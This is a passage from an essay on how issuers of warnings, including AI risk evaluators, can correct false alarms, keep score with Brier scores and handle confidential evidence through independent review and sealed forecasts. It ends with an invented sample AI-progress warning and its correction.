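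The original mistake gave people no reason to think the agency was dishonest, but a long silence after a mistake can look like concealment, even when the real cause is a missing procedure or a forgotten password. McGinnis said the commission would recommend that agencies write procedures for false alerts in advance and send corrections over the same systems as the alert. For a holder, this means deciding before the warning goes out who can withdraw it, and keeping a list of everyone who received it. If the holder warned three ministers by confidential letter, a correction in the appendix of the next technical report probably won't reach them.

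Hawaiian officials knew that there was no missile, but a holder will usually have to correct a warning while still in doubt. Suppose a holder estimates a danger at 30% and asks for an inspection, which is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. If new tests lower the estimate to 10%, the holder should publish the lower figure at once but keep asking for the inspection. If the estimate falls to 3%, the holder should withdraw the request but should not announce that there is no danger. A warner embarrassed by one false alarm may be tempted to overcorrect by giving such false reassurance.

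### Whether explanations repair the damage

Mileti and Sorensen listed the cry-wolf effect among the "myths" that hinder public warnings. They claimed that a false alarm doesn't make later warnings less effective if people learn the reasons for it, and that an explained false alarm may even make people more aware of the hazard. They accepted that false alarms would do harm if they were frequent, nobody tried to explain them, and responding was expensive. They cited no particular study in that passage.

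*False Alarms and Near Misses*, the briefing note from University College London, repeats the claim that the public usually responds to later warnings as readily as before if it understands why a false alarm happened. The note distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones, and says that warnings have become less effective over time for hazards with a high false alarm ratio.

Later research doesn't settle whether explaining a false alarm preserves credibility, as Mileti and Sorensen claim. The tornado studies that found a cry-wolf effect compared areas with more and fewer false alarms, but did not record whether anyone had explained them. The hurricane studies that found little effect covered storms that people could follow on television, so they could see why the forecast had failed. This fits the claim, but people may have kept evacuating because they had seen the damage hurricanes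 do.

Bolton and Katok ran a second study with 118 students, all of whom faced the cost of 75. Before the game, they told some of the students that they had worked out the recommendation by comparing the cost with the average expected loss. This explanation did not significantly increase the share of best choices, but it appeared to soften the effect of errors. When students were advised to change course, each wrong forecast cut the odds that they would do so by about 8% if they received only the recommendation, 5% if it came with an explanation, and 3% if it came with a probability. Giving both the explanation and the probability was no better than giving the probability alone.

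Explaining how forecasts are made is therefore a poor substitute for giving a probability. But the students learned only how the advice worked in general, not why a particular forecast had failed. The result is evidence against the idea that people will forgive errors once they understand forecasting, but much weaker evidence about Mileti and Sorensen's claim. A direct test of that claim would give two groups the same false alarm, explain it to only one, and compare how they respond to the next warning.

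Until someone runs that test, it seems reasonable to expect an explanation to help when it gives people a reason to trust the next warning more. For example, operators could say that a worker set off the siren by mistake and that two people must now approve every alert. Admitting the mistake without announcing a fix gives people no reason to trust the next warning more, and may sound worse the second time. People in Carnation, the town below the dam, learned that a crew had caused the first false alarm, but seven more followed. By then, an explanation could only confirm that the operators had not fixed the system.

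A useful explanation of a wrong warning separates what the warner knew at the time from what they learned later. Suppose an evaluator issued a warning in March because scores on three tests had jumped, then found in June that the answers to one test had leaked. The evaluator should publish the March reasoning unchanged, say that the leak was discovered in June, and recalculate the estimate from the other two tests. Readers can then judge, with less risk of hindsight bias, whether the evaluator should have caught the leak in March.

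Whoever issued the warning should also explain whether the claim was false, early, improbable, averted or untestable, and why. If they say the warning prevented the event, they should be able to name what somebody did differently because of the warning.

### Keeping score

A forecaster can explain away one wrong warning more easily than a complete record of forecasts. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

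Suppose a holder gives ten events a 20% chance each, and two of them happen. Someone counting failures would say that the holder was wrong eight times out of ten. The holder's Brier score is

(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16

A sceptic who gave every event a 0% chance scores 0.20, and an alarmist who gave every event 60% scores 0.32. The holder has the best record of the three, even though most of the feared events never happened. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly kept such a record when they publicly graded the predictions in *AI 2027*.

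The record has to include every forecast, reassuring ones as well as alarming ones. A company that makes 20 forecasts and publishes only the five that did best will look much more accurate than it is. Companies should publish each forecast when they make it, or at least announce that it exists.

Scores are least informative about the rarest dangers. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a Brier score only 0.0001 better than a sceptic who says 0%, so telling them apart would take many thousands of forecasts. A logarithmic score gives an unlimited penalty to anyone who put 0% on something that happens, but only after the disaster. Forecasters can build a record sooner by predicting smaller things that lead up to the danger, such as next quarter's test scores or the share of experiments that AI designs. A good record on these shows competence at measuring progress,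 though not necessarily at predicting what people will do with it.

### When the holder can't show the evidence

Credibility is harder to keep after a wrong warning when the evidence is confidential. A weather service can publish its radar images after a false alarm, but an AI developer may be unwilling to publish the data behind a failed warning for years. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the warning was an honest mistake or made up.

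#### Independent review

A developer can let outsiders examine the evidence and publish their own conclusions. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said some safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so evaluators would read it and share evidence and conclusions instead. It also said evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

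A review of this kind can establish that the evidence exists and that someone outside the company found it persuasive, but not that the reviewer interpreted it well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence lets other scientists check that judgement, and makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Cotra wrote this in September in a personal capacity, not for METR. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later, fell well short of that ideal because of Anthropic's redactions.

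Members of the British Parliament have tried to check the assessment for themselves. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day that these were reasons not to publish the material, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

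Byrne's argument is stronger. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so Anthropic's stated reason applies to the committee only if the material might leak. That risk is real, but Anthropic could reduce it by letting members or their advisers read the report in a secure room. A second reading of that report would also be more useful than a second opinion on the public version, because the new readers could disagree with METR about what the evidence means.

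#### Disclosing what the redactions affected

A reviewer who can't publish some of the evidence can still say how much their conclusions depend on it. METR did this in a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. In its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

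When an evaluator discloses which conclusions rest on unpublished evidence, readers know which ones they can check and which they have to take on trust. For example, if the evaluator estimates a speed-up from public scores but infers its cause from unpublished interviews, readers can recalculate the speed-up and give the explanation less weight. They still won't know what the interviews support, or whether they would have interpreted them the same way.

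The terms of a review also affect its credibility. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a METR review published in October, stated that Anthropic had made no redactions, but Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. Suppose a company with that right commissions ten reviews, of which five are favourable and five critical, and vetoes three of the critical ones. The public sees five favourable reviews and two critical ones, and the reviewers for all seven can truthfully say that the company removed nothing from their reports. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed the veto and expected different terms in future. An evaluator can guard against selective publication by announcing each review when it begins, so that people could notice if a report never appeared.

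#### Sealed forecasts

A holder can also prove later what it forecast today. It writes the forecast in a file, adds a long string of random characters, and runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short code. Changing a single letter produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the code. The holder publishes the code now and the file later. If anyone then runs the file through the same formula and gets the same code, the holder must have written the forecast no later than the day it published the code. The random characters prevent outsiders from uncovering a short forecast early by guessing its text and checking each guess against the code.

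An organization could seal the reasoning behind a warning and open it later, which would be useful if the warning failed. Training methods that are valuable secrets in 2027 may be common knowledge by 2029. If the organization opens its reasoning then, readers can see whether it had real grounds for the warning or made them up afterwards. They can also see whether its private estimate matched its public one, a comparison only METR was able to make for Anthropic's August report.

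The code proves nothing about the quality of the evidence, or even that the holder believed the forecast. Three yes-or-no questions have only eight possible sets of answers, so a holder could seal all eight and later open only the correct one. To prevent this, the holder should number its sealed forecasts and leave copies with a third party who will open all of them on fixed dates. Sealing a forecast is also no substitute for a warning, because nobody can act on a forecast they can't read.

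### A model warning and its correction

The following invented warning comes from an outside evaluator that has seen one developer's confidential data.

> January 11, 2027. We think there is a 30% chance that this developer's models will improve at least three times as fast in 2027 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. They are now improving about twice as fast. Our estimate rests partly on public test scores and partly on internal data that we can't publish. Without the internal data, we would say 15%. By February 15, 2028, a second evaluator will calculate the speed-up for 2027 from this developer's models alone, using the index and main method of METR's November 2026 assessment. The event we are warning about will have happened if the central estimate is 3 or more, and not otherwise. We ask the government to appoint inspectors to read the internal data by March 31. We are not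 asking anyone to halt development. This warning expires on December 31, 2027, and nobody should cite it as current after that. We have sealed our full reasons and published the code. A law firm holds the file and will open it on January 1, 2030.

The warning names one measure in advance because different measures could lead to different conclusions about whether it was right, just as METR's estimate of the speed-up depended on whose models it included. An author who could choose the measure afterwards could claim success in almost any year. The test uses a published estimate because nobody can observe the true pace exactly.

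The cut-off is 3 because a reading that high would be harder to dismiss as measurement error. METR's confidence interval for the current speed-up reached 2.8, as Bot Mutiny reported, so an estimate could easily pass a cut-off of 2 by chance, with no further acceleration.

Saying what the estimate would be without the internal data shows readers how much they are taking on trust. A legislator who doesn't trust the evaluator can use the 15% and may still think an inspection worthwhile. A warning that stayed in force indefinitely would add to alarm fatigue, so this one has an expiry date, after which the evaluator must make a new estimate to keep warning.

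Suppose the second evaluator arrives at a speed-up of 1.7. The author might then publish this correction.

> February 16, 2028. The tripling we warned about on January 11, 2027 did not happen. The independent estimate for the year is a factor of 1.7. We are sending this correction to everyone who received the warning. We gave the event a 30% chance, so the result alone doesn't prove our estimate wrong, but one of our reasons was wrong. We expected AI to take over more of the developer's research than it did, because we underestimated an obstacle that was already visible in the internal data. The developer has asked us not to describe the obstacle, but the inspectors have seen the same data and can say whether they agree with our explanation. The inspectors began work in April and did not ask the developer to slow down, and we have no reason to think our warning caused the slower pace. Progress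 is still faster than before October 2025, and we are not saying that the danger has passed. We put the chance of a tripling in 2028 at 12%, and we ask the government to keep the inspectors in place. This was our fourth forecast. We gave the others chances of 10%, 20% and 40%, and only the last of those events happened. Our average Brier score is 0.125, while someone who had said 0% each time would have scored 0.25. Four forecasts are too few to prove that we are good at forecasting.

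The second paragraph of the correction is the hardest to write honestly, because few readers would object if the author stopped after its first sentence. An event with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen. But the author knows that part of the reasoning was bad, and readers will see that when the sealed file is opened in 2030. Admitting the error now makes the author look somewhat less competent but protects their reputation for honesty. It also helps that the request was modest. The government paid for an inspection, not a year's halt, so even a minister who thinks the forecast was poor has little reason to call it reckless.

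If the second evaluator had instead measured a speed-up of 3.2, newspapers would probably have praised the author's foresight. But the forecast's Brier score would have been 0.49, much worse than the 0.09 it received when the tripling didn't happen, because the author had thought a tripling probably wouldn't happen. An author who publishes a correction when the tripling doesn't happen should also publish one when it does, and explain why the estimate was so low.
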